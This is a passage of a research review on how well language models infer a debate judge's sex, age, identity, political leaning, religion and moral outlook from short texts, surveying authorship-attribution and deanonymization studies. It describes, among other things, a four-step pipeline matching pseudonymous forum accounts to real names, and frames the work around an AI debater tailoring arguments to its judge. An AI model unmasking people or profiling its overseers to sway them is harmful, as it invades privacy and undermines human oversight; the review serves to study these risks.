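GPT-3.5 did well on sex, ethnicity and education, but only modestly on age, even with just two age groups. On sexual orientation it did far worse than the baseline. About 93% of the users were straight, so most of its errors must have been straight people it labelled gay or bisexual, and these people made up at least a quarter of the sample. It gave too much weight to weak cues and too little to how few users were gay or bisexual. A debater that made the same mistake about judges' religion would be right more often if it assumed that every judge belonged to the majority religion.

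In an early run, removing every profile that contained words revealing the writer's sex lowered the accuracy for sex only from 90% to 88%. The subject of the essay seemed to matter more, since accuracy was 80% on essays that school students had written on set topics. The students' situation is closer to a debate judge's than the OkCupid users' is, because somebody else chose the subject and they had no particular reason to describe themselves.

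Accuracy drops further when a model sees just one post. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Simón and Wilson compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with RoBERTa, a small language model they trained on several thousand labelled Reddit posts. GPT-4o, which had no such training, did slightly better than RoBERTa on sex (0.76 against 0.72) but much worse on age (0.41 against 0.66).

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on only 100 posts and RoBERTa on 700, so the four-point gap between them on sex could easily be due to chance. The gap on age is too large to explain that way. The task had five age bands, including "under 19" and "19 to 26", and many of the users were close to the boundary between those two. Unlike GPT-4o, RoBERTa could learn from its training posts how common each band was. GPT-4o's wrong answers were often nearer to the right band than RoBERTa's, so it seems to have had a fair idea of people's ages without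 being able to place them precisely. Frontier models still make errors on age. A rough idea would often be enough for a debater, since few arguments would persuade a judge of 25 and fail with one of 28.

How much a post reveals also depends on where it appears. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained simple classifiers on over a million Reddit comments by people who had stated their own traits elsewhere on the site. Sex, being American and being under 25 were somewhat easier to predict than personality type. Forums about feminism were not especially good for predicting sex, while forums about personal finance were good for predicting several traits, because people there described their jobs, plans and family circumstances. The classifiers could tell introverts from extroverts more easily in a forum about Donald Trump than in one for teenagers, perhaps because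 the political comments were longer and more argumentative. The study is weak, since it reported only the combinations of forum and trait that had looked promising in earlier runs, but it suggests that arguing about politics can reveal traits that small talk doesn't.

### Naming the writer

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words from an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television series into Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written them. Claude named her, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper wrote in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that she had switched off Claude's memory and that a friend got the same answer on his own computer.

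Piper usually writes political columns, so she also tested other kinds of writing. Claude also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT identified her from the review and the application essay. The models' explanations for their answers were often nonsense. For example, one of Claude's explanations was that members of Piper's social movement were famously fond of the film she had reviewed, which she doubted.

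Claude could not name friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. However, when given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it wrongly guessed two other members of the group, one of them Piper. She suggests that friends pick up each other's writing habits. Claude may also have named Piper too readily, in which case some of her own results would owe a little to luck. A wrong name could still be useful to a debater, because a model that mistook a judge for one of the judge's close friends might well get the judge's politics right.

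Other people who repeated the test got mixed results. One minor blogger found that Claude could name him from a few lines on a hobby he had hardly ever written about. Another writer tried eight texts, and Claude identified him from four, mostly those whose subject pointed to him. When the minor blogger tried Anthropic's newer model, Opus 4.8, it gave no correct answers and refused much more often. It was hard to tell from the outside whether the model had become worse at the task or had learned to decline it.

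In a much larger later study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models 18,677 texts, one at a time, and asked them to identify each author with no web access and no list of candidates. Of these texts, 15,136 were peer reviews that researchers had written in 2020 for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers' names had never been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 22%, and the only open-weight model tested, from DeepSeek, for 5%.

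Peer reviews are probably the closest thing in this research to what a debate judge writes. A reviewer reads someone else's argument, asks questions about it and says what is unconvincing. But reviewers are specialists who publish in the same field, and a review is usually much longer than a judge's question. Fable 5.2 identified writers more often from longer texts. In a smaller set of private reviews, it named the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews and 31% of meta-reviews, which are shorter summaries of other people's reviews. It named the writer of 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

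The best predictor of whether a model could identify a writer was how familiar it already was with that person. Desai and colleagues had the models rate their familiarity with each name or username from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. The same pattern appeared on Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year, 13% of comments by those with up to 50 posts, and 2% of comments by those with none.

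A model can sometimes name a writer from the subject alone, because few people work on it. To see how much this explained, Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent research papers and asked it to name two people who worked on the problem. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers. It reached 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when it read the full text and had to name the author. So the subject helps, but most of the success came from details that keywords leave out. Some of these details are obvious, such as writers citing their own work. Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who did this in a public review and 17% of those who didn't.

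Fable 5.2 had a 55% success rate, but its stated confidence was fairly well calibrated, or at least cautious. On the public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more. Only 0.3% of its answers gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or more. A debater with this ability could act only on its confident guesses about a judge's identity and seldom be wrong.

Rewriting the text gives some protection. Desai and colleagues had a model rephrase the texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. On the private reviews, the accuracy of the two models they tested fell from about 41% to about 15%. Rewriting worked less well for famous writers. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, and still identified 27 or 28 after rewriting. Debate organisers could rephrase judges' questions in the same way, but this might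 lose the exact point that an honest debater needed to answer.

### Searching for the writer

All of these results rely on what the model learned in training. A model that can search the web can also identify people by looking for them online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. All of them had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, where people publish their careers under their real names. A model summarised each user's posts, and Lermen and colleagues removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent then searched the web for a person who fitted the summary, and could decline to answer if it found nobody convincing. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

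People who link their forum account to their real name are not trying very hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say they were easier to find than most pseudonymous users would be. A second test avoided this problem by using interviews that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed, in which an AI system asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their work. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It appeared to get 9 right and 2 wrong, and gave no name for the other 22. These numbers are approximate because Lermen and colleagues had to check the matches by hand. The interviews resemble a judge's exchange with a debater more than forum posts do, so the lower success rate is probably a better guide to how often a judge could identify a debater.

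The agent's searches are hard to analyse, so Lermen and colleagues also built a step-by-step version. The task was to match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to one of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts:

1. A model summarises what each account's posts reveal about its owner.
2. A second program turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
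3. A model reads those 100 summaries and chooses the likeliest match, or none.
4. A stronger model checks the choice and states its confidence, and the system reports only matches above a chosen threshold.

The system found 45.1% of the people when the threshold was set so that 99% of the reported matches were correct. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as employer, city and programming language, found 0.1%.

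More text made people easier to find. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across different film forums, using only their opinions of films. At a threshold where 90% of matches were correct, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Similarly, an anonymous judge's questions in one debate could reveal little, but a debater that saw the judge's questions from many debates could combine them and might recognise the judge from one debate to the next.

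### From a name to an opinion

A debater that can name its judge may not need to infer much else. Suppose the judge in the debate on assisted dying once wrote a newspaper column about her father's death in a hospice. If the column was in the debater's training data, the debater might remember what she argued. If the rules allow web access, it could look the column up. It would then know far more about her than if it had only guessed that she is probably religious and over 50. The identification studies didn't test whether models could go on to find a named person's views, so we can only infer how well a debater would do this, but looking up a known person's published opinions is a routine task for current models.

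The danger is mainly to people with a lot of public writing, such as academics, journalists and heavy users of online forums. This group includes many of the experts organisers would want to judge a specialised debate. Michael and colleagues kept the judge's name hidden until after the debate. That precaution might fail to protect a well-known professor from a model like Fable 5.2, while still protecting most members of the public. Web search widens the group somewhat, because an agent can find people who have published only a career history. But a debater that learned from LinkedIn that a judge is a nurse in Leeds would still have to guess what she thinks about assisted dying.

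## Political leaning

A debater that does not know who its judge is might still be able to guess the judge's politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in GPT-4o (OpenAI's flagship in 2024) and Llama-3.1-8B (a much smaller open model). Both did better than chance from a single text, and GPT-4o did considerably better with several texts by the same person. However, everyone in the data had sided with one of the two main American parties, so the results may not hold for moderates or for people in other countries.

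### Guesses from one text

The first set of texts came from Debate.org, a website where members of the public held written debates. Lee and colleagues used texts from 3,511 users who had stated a party, 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats. Each text contained everything one user wrote in one debate. The user who started a debate assigned it to one of 23 categories, such as politics, religion or music, and Lee and colleagues treated every category except politics as general.

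Reddit users don't state a party, so Lee and colleagues labeled people by whether their comments had earned more upvotes than downvotes, on average, in a partisan forum, either r/Conservative or r/democrats. They sampled 1,000 people from each forum and collected up to 100 recent comments per person, leaving out anything posted in those two forums. They treated everything a person had written in one forum as a single text. To check the party labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the partisan forums and guessed the writers' parties. They were right 85% of the time on average, so most of the labels are probably correct.

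The models had to label every text "Republican" or "Democratic", with no "neither" option, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The scores below are F1 averaged over the two parties, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Texts | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o | Political | 0.711 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 0.619 | 0.534 |
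| Llama-3.1-8B | Political | 0.681 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 0.595 | 0.520 |

Because the two groups were nearly equal in size, an F1 of 0.647 means GPT-4o was right roughly 65% of the time. It scored about 0.5 on the texts where it rated its confidence lowest, and above 0.8 on those where it rated its confidence highest.

On general Debate.org texts, GPT-4o barely beat a classifier that Lee and colleagues had trained on word counts (0.619 against 0.612). It did clearly better on political texts (0.711 against 0.623), probably because it could follow what the writer was arguing. People on Debate.org were each defending a side, whereas an AI debate judge who puts hard questions to both debaters gives a model much less argument to follow, and usually writes less too. Both models are old by now, though, and newer ones may well infer more from the same text, as they do when identifying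 authors. But no model can do better than chance on text that contains no evidence of its writer's party, such as some comments about football.

Even politicians' tweets can be hard to classify one at a time. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, and it identified the correct party 64.4% of the time. Some of the tweets contain no political evidence, such as the "Happy Festivus" message Senator Rand Paul posts every December.

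Tam then trained probes on the model's activations as it read the same tweets. The probe in her main analysis had an AUC of 0.945, which means that, given a random tweet from each party, it would score the Republican one as more Republican 94.5% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with 64.4%, because telling two tweets apart is easier than labelling one. But Tam also reports that the parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If both parties' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would label about 83% of tweets correctly, still far above 64.4%.

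Tam's explanation is that the model has partisan information that affects its tone and framing but often doesn't affect its answer when someone asks it to name a party. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned how each party's politicians write from nearly 200,000 labelled tweets, while the model had none to learn from when it answered the question. Garg's reanalysis of earlier probes showed how much they could predict from wording alone. Tam's probes did little better than chance on the model's first few layers, but this doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because they used the activations at the end of each tweet, where the early layers contain little information about the preceding words.

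In another experiment, Tam pushed Llama's activations along the probe's direction while the model completed sentences on disputed subjects. The push changed which authorities the model cited. On a $15 minimum wage, a push to the left led it to cite the Economic Policy Institute, which favours higher minimum wages, and a push to the right led it to cite the libertarian Cato Institute. It also credited real politicians from the matching party with quotations that Tam could not trace. The effect was uneven, since Llama opposed repealing Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, whichever way she pushed. This does not show that the model adapts to a reader's party, but a debater that did might well start by changing which sources it cites.

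### Combining several guesses

Lee and colleagues combined a model's guesses about each person in three ways:

1. **Majority vote.** The person gets whichever party the model named for more of their texts.
2. **Confidence-weighted average.** A "Republican" guess counts as 1 and a "Democratic" guess as 0. Each guess has a weight equal to the model's confidence in it, and an average above 0.5 means "Republican".
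3. **Maximum confidence.** The method keeps only the texts on which the model was most confident about that person, and takes a majority vote among those.

These methods can disagree. Suppose that a model reads five texts by one writer:

| Subject (invented) | Guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prayer in schools | Democratic | 5 |
| Income tax | Republican | 4 |
| Gun ownership | Republican | 4 |
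| Superhero films | Democratic | 1 |
| Football | Democratic | 1 |

The majority vote is Democratic, by three to two. The confidence-weighted average is (4 + 4) / (5 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 8/15, or 0.53, which rounds to 1, meaning Republican. The maximum-confidence method returns Democratic because the only text with the top rating of 5 is classified as Democratic.

The best answer depends on how often guesses at each confidence level are right. The two guesses with a confidence of 1 should get almost no weight, because GPT-4o's least confident guesses were close to chance, yet they decide the majority vote. Suppose guesses at level 5 are right 85% of the time and those at level 4 are right 70% of the time. By the odds rule, the text on prayer gives odds of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, that the writer is a Democrat. The texts on tax and guns each give odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1, that the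 writer is a Republican, and together they give 5.4 to 1. The evidence almost cancels out, leaving a 51% probability that the writer is a Democrat. All three methods name a party without showing how close the result is.

The maximum-confidence method did best in 10 of 12 comparisons. On general texts alone, it raised GPT-4o's score from 0.619 to 0.685 on Debate.org and from 0.606 to 0.799 on Reddit. The confidence-weighted average usually came second.

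The improvement on Reddit came from a few texts per user rather than from many faint hints added together. The average Reddit user had 21 general texts, and the maximum-confidence method used only 2.4 of them. On Debate.org, it used 1.6 out of 5.4. The method seems to work by finding the one or two revealing texts a person wrote, and a larger collection is more likely to contain one. When Lee and colleagues split the texts into five parts and scored each part separately, GPT-4o reached only 0.649 on Debate.org and 0.689 on Reddit, presumably because each part held fewer texts per person.

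Another way to combine texts is to have one model write a profile of someone from their old posts, which a second model then uses when it reads a new post. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, using posts from politics.com, a forum whose users had stated their own affiliations. The models correctly identified whether the writer of a single post was on the left or the right 34% to 42.5% of the time without a profile, and 53.5% to 74% of the time with one. The profile included the first model's guess at the person's leaning, so the second model may often have repeated that guess. Profiles built from 10 to 20 posts did nearly as well as longer ones, as long as the researchers chose posts with a lot of political vocabulary.

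### Differences between topics

Political leaning is much easier to infer from texts on some topics than on others. Using the maximum-confidence method on Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.750 from texts about politics and 0.742 from texts about religion. Scores were a little lower for science (0.698) and health (0.687), and lower still for sport, music, fashion and film. On Reddit, the score for politics was 0.829. Mostly the same topics were easy or hard for Llama-3.1-8B, whose topic scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit.

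A debate on assisted dying involves religion, health and law, so a judge's questions would probably reveal more than questions about sport would. But the high score for religion may be specific to the United States. A model could work out from a debate about God that the writer is an evangelical Christian, then guess "Republican" because most white evangelicals vote that way. That guess would often be wrong in a country where religion and party are less closely linked.

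Lee and colleagues found two factors that correlate with how revealing a topic is. The first is how close it is to political language. To measure this, they used a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of 768 numbers, averaged the lists within each category, and measured how similar each average was to the one for politics. On Debate.org, categories closer to politics had higher scores (correlation 0.57). The correlation was 0.62 when they used only the debates' titles.

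The other is user overlap, the number of people who took part in both a given category and politics divided by the number who took part in either. If 400 people had debated religion, 600 had debated politics and 250 had done both, the overlap would be 250/750, or 0.33. This measure correlated at 0.63 with GPT-4o's score on Debate.org. A second measure, which adjusts for the overlap expected by chance, correlated at 0.47.

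Lee and colleagues suggest that people who often argue about politics carry their vocabulary and habits into other subjects. This is plausible, but politically active people may also steer a conversation about health towards health insurance, which would make the language in the health category more political too. With only 22 general categories, the data can't separate these explanations. If habits do carry over, the political leaning of a judge who follows politics closely would be easier to infer than that of a judge who doesn't, even when neither mentions a party.

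Some of the "general" text may also have been political. GPT-4o categorised the Reddit forums from their descriptions, and it put AskLibertarians under philosophy, climateskeptics under science and MarchAgainstNazis under society. The researchers also collected the comments around September 2024, shortly before a presidential election, when politics probably came up in more places than usual. To test whether this mattered, they trained a classifier on half of the users to recognise political texts, then removed everything it flagged from the other half's general texts. GPT-4o's score on general texts fell from 0.685 to 0.670 on Debate.org and from 0.799 to 0.722 on Reddit. The classifier was not very accurate on Reddit, with an F1 of 0.673, so some political texts probably remained.

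Lee and colleagues also took each word in a category of texts and averaged GPT-4o's confidence over the texts that contained it. "Penny", "foods" and "car" had low averages. "Tax", "abortion" and "climate" had high averages, as did some words with no obvious political meaning, including "Tesla" in texts about cars, "boomer" in texts about entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in texts about music. GPT-4o's guesses were more accurate on texts that contained high-confidence words.

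Some of these words were more common in one party. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to mention Taylor Swift or the electric car maker Rivian. But the two parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often. The word "abortion" alone is therefore almost no evidence of a writer's party (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), so GPT-4o must have been using what people wrote about abortion. The averages don't prove that the name "Taylor Swift" changed any guess, since texts that mention her may contain other clues, and nobody tested the same texts with her name removed.

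Cultural cues can also go out of date. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, before Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. A model that learned about Tesla owners before the endorsement could easily misread the politics of a judge who mentions selling a Tesla.

### Moderates and people with mixed views

A model that must choose between two parties will assign one to a judge who supports neither. Lee and colleagues' data include no such people, so they don't show how confident GPT-4o would be about them. If its confidence were low, the guess would do little harm, because a careful debater would ignore it. If GPT-4o were as confident about independents as about party supporters, its confidence ratings would be a poor guide to a real panel of judges.

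Many people don't fit the labels "left" and "right". Of the 257 politics.com users who stated an affiliation, 73 called themselves centrist, independent, libertarian or Green. Sucu and colleagues write that 257 users remained after they removed everyone who was not clearly on the left or right, but only 184 users fit that description. If the other 73 stayed in the test, any answer of "left" or "right" about them would have counted as wrong. This might partly explain why the models scored below 50% on a choice between two options.

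*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few tests that include moderates. The test covered 1,384 people from several countries, many of them British, who had described their own politics in a survey and shared their usernames on X, then called Twitter. The models received only the username and could look up the account. GPT-4o correctly classified 59% of people as liberal, moderate or conservative. OpenAI's o3, a later model that reasons at length before answering, was correct for 42%. Both models were less accurate on politics than on the other three traits in the survey data, and both were right about gender nearly 80% of the time.

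GPT-4o's 59% accuracy may be about what a program would get by always answering "moderate". Alizadeh and colleagues merged three of the survey's five answers, "somewhat liberal", "moderate" and "somewhat conservative", into one middle group, which was probably by far the largest. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a link to the profile instead of the username, its accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. The model was also significantly worse at recognising conservatives than liberals or moderates.

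Models may also exaggerate what party supporters believe. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' estimates of the American parties' positions with people's survey responses, and found that the models placed the parties further apart than the responses did. Under the odds rule, this would be like treating a cue with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if it were 3. A debater that did this would be too sure of a judge's party after one remark about taxes, and then too sure of the judge's other views.

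The second mistake could matter more, because party only roughly predicts a person's view on a single question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats oppose assisted dying. If the judge is equally likely to belong to either party, there is a 47.5% chance that the judge is opposed. If the debater then reads one text and becomes 65% sure that the judge is a Republican, that chance rises to 0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 35%, or about 51%. Learning this much about the judge's party therefore barely helps the debater predict how the judge will vote.

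### Left–right scales

Unlike a pair of labels, a scale can represent moderates. Le Mens and Gallego (2025), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked models to rate tweets by US senators from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or to answer "NA" if a tweet had no political content. They then averaged the ratings of up to 100 tweets by each senator. With the best models, these averages correlated above 0.9 with the senators' positions calculated from their votes in Congress. The averages also ordered senators within the same party well, so the models were doing more than recognising Republicans and Democrats.

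The method worked outside the United States too. Le Mens and Gallego applied it to British party manifestos and to 36 European Parliament speeches about state subsidies, in ten languages. For the speeches, they replaced the left-right scale with one from "anti-subsidy" to "pro-subsidy". The best models' ratings again agreed closely with human readers' ratings. A debater could use a scale like this to estimate a judge's position on the question under debate without first guessing the judge's party.

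Averaging can hide mixed views. A judge whose questions score 20 and 80 has the same average as one whose questions both score 50. The first might be a trade unionist who wants higher taxes and opposes abortion, while the second might have no strong opinions on either. They would probably respond to different arguments. Separate scales help, and Le Mens and Gallego rated the British manifestos once on economic policy and once on social policy. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues used six scales, including immigration and the environment, in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*. The models' ratings of party manifestos typically had correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 with surveys of experts.

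Unlike senators and parties, most people don't write to make their political positions known. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a study of people who use AI agents, only about 14% used openly partisan vocabulary. A language model could still give everyone a political score, but its scores barely correlated with those from two older methods, at 0.13 for one that counts partisan phrases and 0.09 for one that looks at which politicians a person mentions. The model may have picked up subtler evidence that the older methods miss, or it may have been guessing, and comparing the methods can't show which.

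The models that Benoit and colleagues tested disagreed with the experts more about decentralisation, a subject on which manifestos tend to avoid stating unpopular positions. The experts could draw on what they already knew about the parties, while the models had only the manifestos. A debater would have the same difficulty with an unknown judge who keeps quiet about a controversial view.

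## Religion and moral outlook

Religious content in a text doesn't necessarily show what the writer believes. Suppose the judge in the debate on assisted dying writes, "The bishops say life is God's gift, but why should that bind a patient who doesn't believe in God?" A program that looks for religious content will find plenty, but the writer could be an atheist, or a Catholic who thinks the law should leave non-believers alone. A devout judge might also ask, "How long do the doctors have to decide?", which contains nothing religious.

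Moral content can mislead in the same way. A judge who asks, "Why is it disloyal for a daughter to support her father's choice?" brings up loyalty to reject an appeal to it. So a model may be very good at detecting religious or moral content but poor at inferring a writer's faith or values. Content is also easier to study than faith or values, because a researcher can label it just by reading the text.

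### Faith on social media

Before language models, researchers could easily learn people's religion from what they wrote about themselves online. *U.S. Religious Landscape on Twitter* (Chen, Weber and Okulicz-Kozaryn, 2014) searched the short biographies on American Twitter profiles for religious keywords and found about 225,000 people who seemed to declare a religion or atheism. The search sometimes mistook a religious word in a biography for the user's own religion. When the researchers checked 200 biographies from each group by hand, 91% of the labels were right on average, but only 78% of the Jewish labels were. One biography wrongly labelled Jewish said "my boss is a Jewish Carpenter", a Christian joke about Jesus. Another user was labelled Hindu because they had worked for a newspaper called The Hindu Business Line.

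The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the members of each group from random users who had declared nothing. They trained each classifier on equal numbers of members and random users, reducing both to match the smallest group, the 204 Hindus. One version used the words in people's tweets, and the other the accounts they followed. The table gives F1 scores for recognising members of each group.

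| Group | From tweets | From accounts followed |
|---|---|---|
| Atheist | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Jewish | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Christian | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Buddhist | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Muslim | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Hindu | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the tweets helped only moderately, even though the researchers had up to 3,200 of them per person. A current language model would probably do better than a word-counting program trained on about 400 people. Many of the undeclared users in the comparison group must have been Christians, and people who announce their faith in a biography probably tweet about it more than other believers. So there is fair evidence that a program can identify openly religious people from many posts, but much less evidence that it can identify quieter believers or work from short texts.

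Testing on equal-sized groups also makes rare faiths look easier to detect than they are. The tweet classifier for Muslims correctly identified 65% of them and wrongly flagged about 25% of the undeclared users. If 2 of 100 judges were Muslim and the same rates applied, the classifier would flag about one of the Muslim judges and about 24 of the others.

The most distinctive words were mostly about religion. Christians stood out for using "jesus", "church" and "pray". Atheists stood out for using "science" and "evidence", but also "religion" and "bible", so a debater that took any mention of the Bible as a sign of faith would mistake some atheist judges for believers.

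*The Language of Religious Affiliation*, a study of 12,815 Facebook users who had stated their affiliation, reports subtler differences. Religious people used more positive emotion words (a correlation of 0.28) and wrote more about family, while non-religious people expressed more anger and wrote more about death. These cues may not carry over to a debate on assisted dying, where everyone writes about death and many questions mention families.

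### Religious language and default assumptions

*Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (Beijen, Pieterse and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B to label more than 880,000 sentences as religious or not. The sentences came from the websites of nine environmental organisations, four secular and five religious. The researchers told the models to ignore purely descriptive references, such as a list of St Paul's letters, and compared the results with those from a list of religious terms.

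| Method | Sentences labelled religious, secular organisations | Sentences labelled religious, religious organisations |
|---|---|---|
| List of terms | 1.5% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5% | 10.4% |

Nobody labelled the full set by hand, so these figures can't show which method was most accurate, but they do show that content and author are only loosely connected. A "religious" label from GPT-4o mini was a strong cue, since sentences with that label were over 20 times as likely to appear on a religious organisation's site as on a secular one's. But the secular organisations published ten times as many sentences, so roughly three in ten of the "religious" sentences were theirs. About nine in ten sentences from the religious organisations contained no religious language that the models recognised, so under the odds rule, a single sentence without such language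 is almost no evidence that its author is secular.

Both models sometimes recognised religious language that contained none of the listed terms, such as a line from Psalm 121, so a debater might notice when a judge echoes scripture without saying so. But the models were inconsistent on borderline cases. One sentence about feeling Mother Earth's heartbeat appeared 12 times in the data, and GPT-4o mini called it religious twice and Llama seven times. The models also disagreed seven times over a complaint about the "Goddamn weather channel", and each sometimes mistook the swear word for religious language. Of the 1,229 sentences that mentioned Mother Earth, each model labelled only a little over a third as religious. Beijen and colleagues suggest that the models mainly recognise organised religion. If so, a debater might mistake a judge who holds nature sacred for a secular one.

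Language models given almost no information about a person tend to describe them as Christian or as having no religion. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to invent profiles of people from just a name or a group label. Christian and unaffiliated were the most common answers overall, but small changes in the prompt had large effects. Given names associated with White people, each model made between 72% and 82% of the profiles Jewish. When the prompt said that the person was White, GPT-4o mini made all 50 profiles Christian. It also made every baby boomer Christian and every millennial unaffiliated.

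These imaginary people had written nothing, so the experiment measured only the models' default assumptions. A debater with the same defaults would start with very different estimates about the judge depending on whether it had seen the judge's name, race or age.

### Moral content

Language models are good at detecting moral content. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on 33,686 tweets, 17,885 Reddit comments and 54,867 passages from news articles, all in English and labelled by people for the five moral foundations. The models had to identify which foundations each text expressed, without being shown any examples.

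People often disagree about such labels, so Skorski and Landowska had to estimate an answer key. Their method treats each annotator's label as a cue, much as the odds rule does:

P(true label | all labels) ∝ P(true label) × the product, over annotators, of P(annotator's label | true label)

The method estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. On Reddit, the average annotator marked care in 58% of the comments that expressed it and 5% of those that didn't. A "yes" from such an annotator multiplies the odds that a comment expresses care by about 11, while a "no" multiplies them by about 0.45. One "yes" and two "no"s therefore still roughly double the odds implied by how common care is. The answer key can thus include concerns that most annotators overlooked, which partly explains why people appear to miss so much.

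Across all the data, the models missed 19.4% of the moral concerns in the answer key, while human annotators missed 52.7%. The models also reported more concerns that weren't there (16.1% against 10.1%). The table compares Claude with the average annotator on Reddit comments, which are probably the closest of the three to a judge's questions.

| Foundation | Missed by Claude | Missed by annotators | False detections, Claude | False detections, annotators |
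|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% | 42.4% | 15.2% | 5.3% |
| Fairness | 12.3% | 40.9% | 27.2% | 9.4% |
| Loyalty | 8.7% | 52.4% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Authority | 16.5% | 56.5% | 17.2% | 5.3% |
| Sanctity | 7.9% | 55.4% | 9.5% | 3.7% |

The method probably made the models look somewhat better than they were. It counted each model as an extra annotator, so the model's labels helped decide the answer key. This matters most for the news passages, which had only 1.3 human labels each on average. Skorski and Landowska also had an independent expert review some posts in which a model had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert agreed with the model in most cases.

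Even if every content label were correct, a debater often couldn't infer the writer's moral outlook from it, because the labels cover violations of a foundation as well as support for it. Claude marked "authority" for a post about whether France's president should get rid of Algeria's "dictator", because the post challenged a ruler, and for a comment that told a cat's owner to report a theft to the police. Neither label shows that the writer has much respect for authority. In a debate on assisted dying, nearly every question is about suffering in some way, so a label of "care" would hardly distinguish one judge from another.

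### Moral concerns of the writer

The YourMorals data contain 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people who also filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores each person on each moral foundation. In *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) concluded from Facebook posts and questionnaire scores that people's moral concerns show in their language, but more clearly for some foundations than for others.

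Explicitly moral words are an unreliable guide to a writer's moral outlook. Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2020) counted such words in the posts of 2,688 people for an earlier conference poster, *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language*. People who used more words for virtues tended to score higher on care and sanctity, and those who used more words for vices tended to score lower on authority. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) cites the later Facebook results as a reason to look well beyond explicitly moral words.

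People seldom use moral language, which probably makes their moral outlook harder to infer from text. Atari and colleagues found it in only 2.2% of Facebook posts and 3.9% of everyday conversation, according to PsyPost. The people in the YourMorals data wrote about 40 posts each, so at that rate the average person would have written less than one moral post. A judge in a moral debate would write far more about morality, which might make the judge's values easier to infer. But the debate would prompt much of that language, so it might reflect the arguments the judge had just read.

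Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on the YourMorals data in two papers. *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024) combined each person's posts, split people into a high and a low half on each moral foundation, and used the classifiers to predict the half from the text. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F1 of 0.640 for moral concerns, against 0.521 for random guessing. The improvement is real but small, and it may be overstated, because the 2024 paper kept only the training runs that had beaten chance on the original text.

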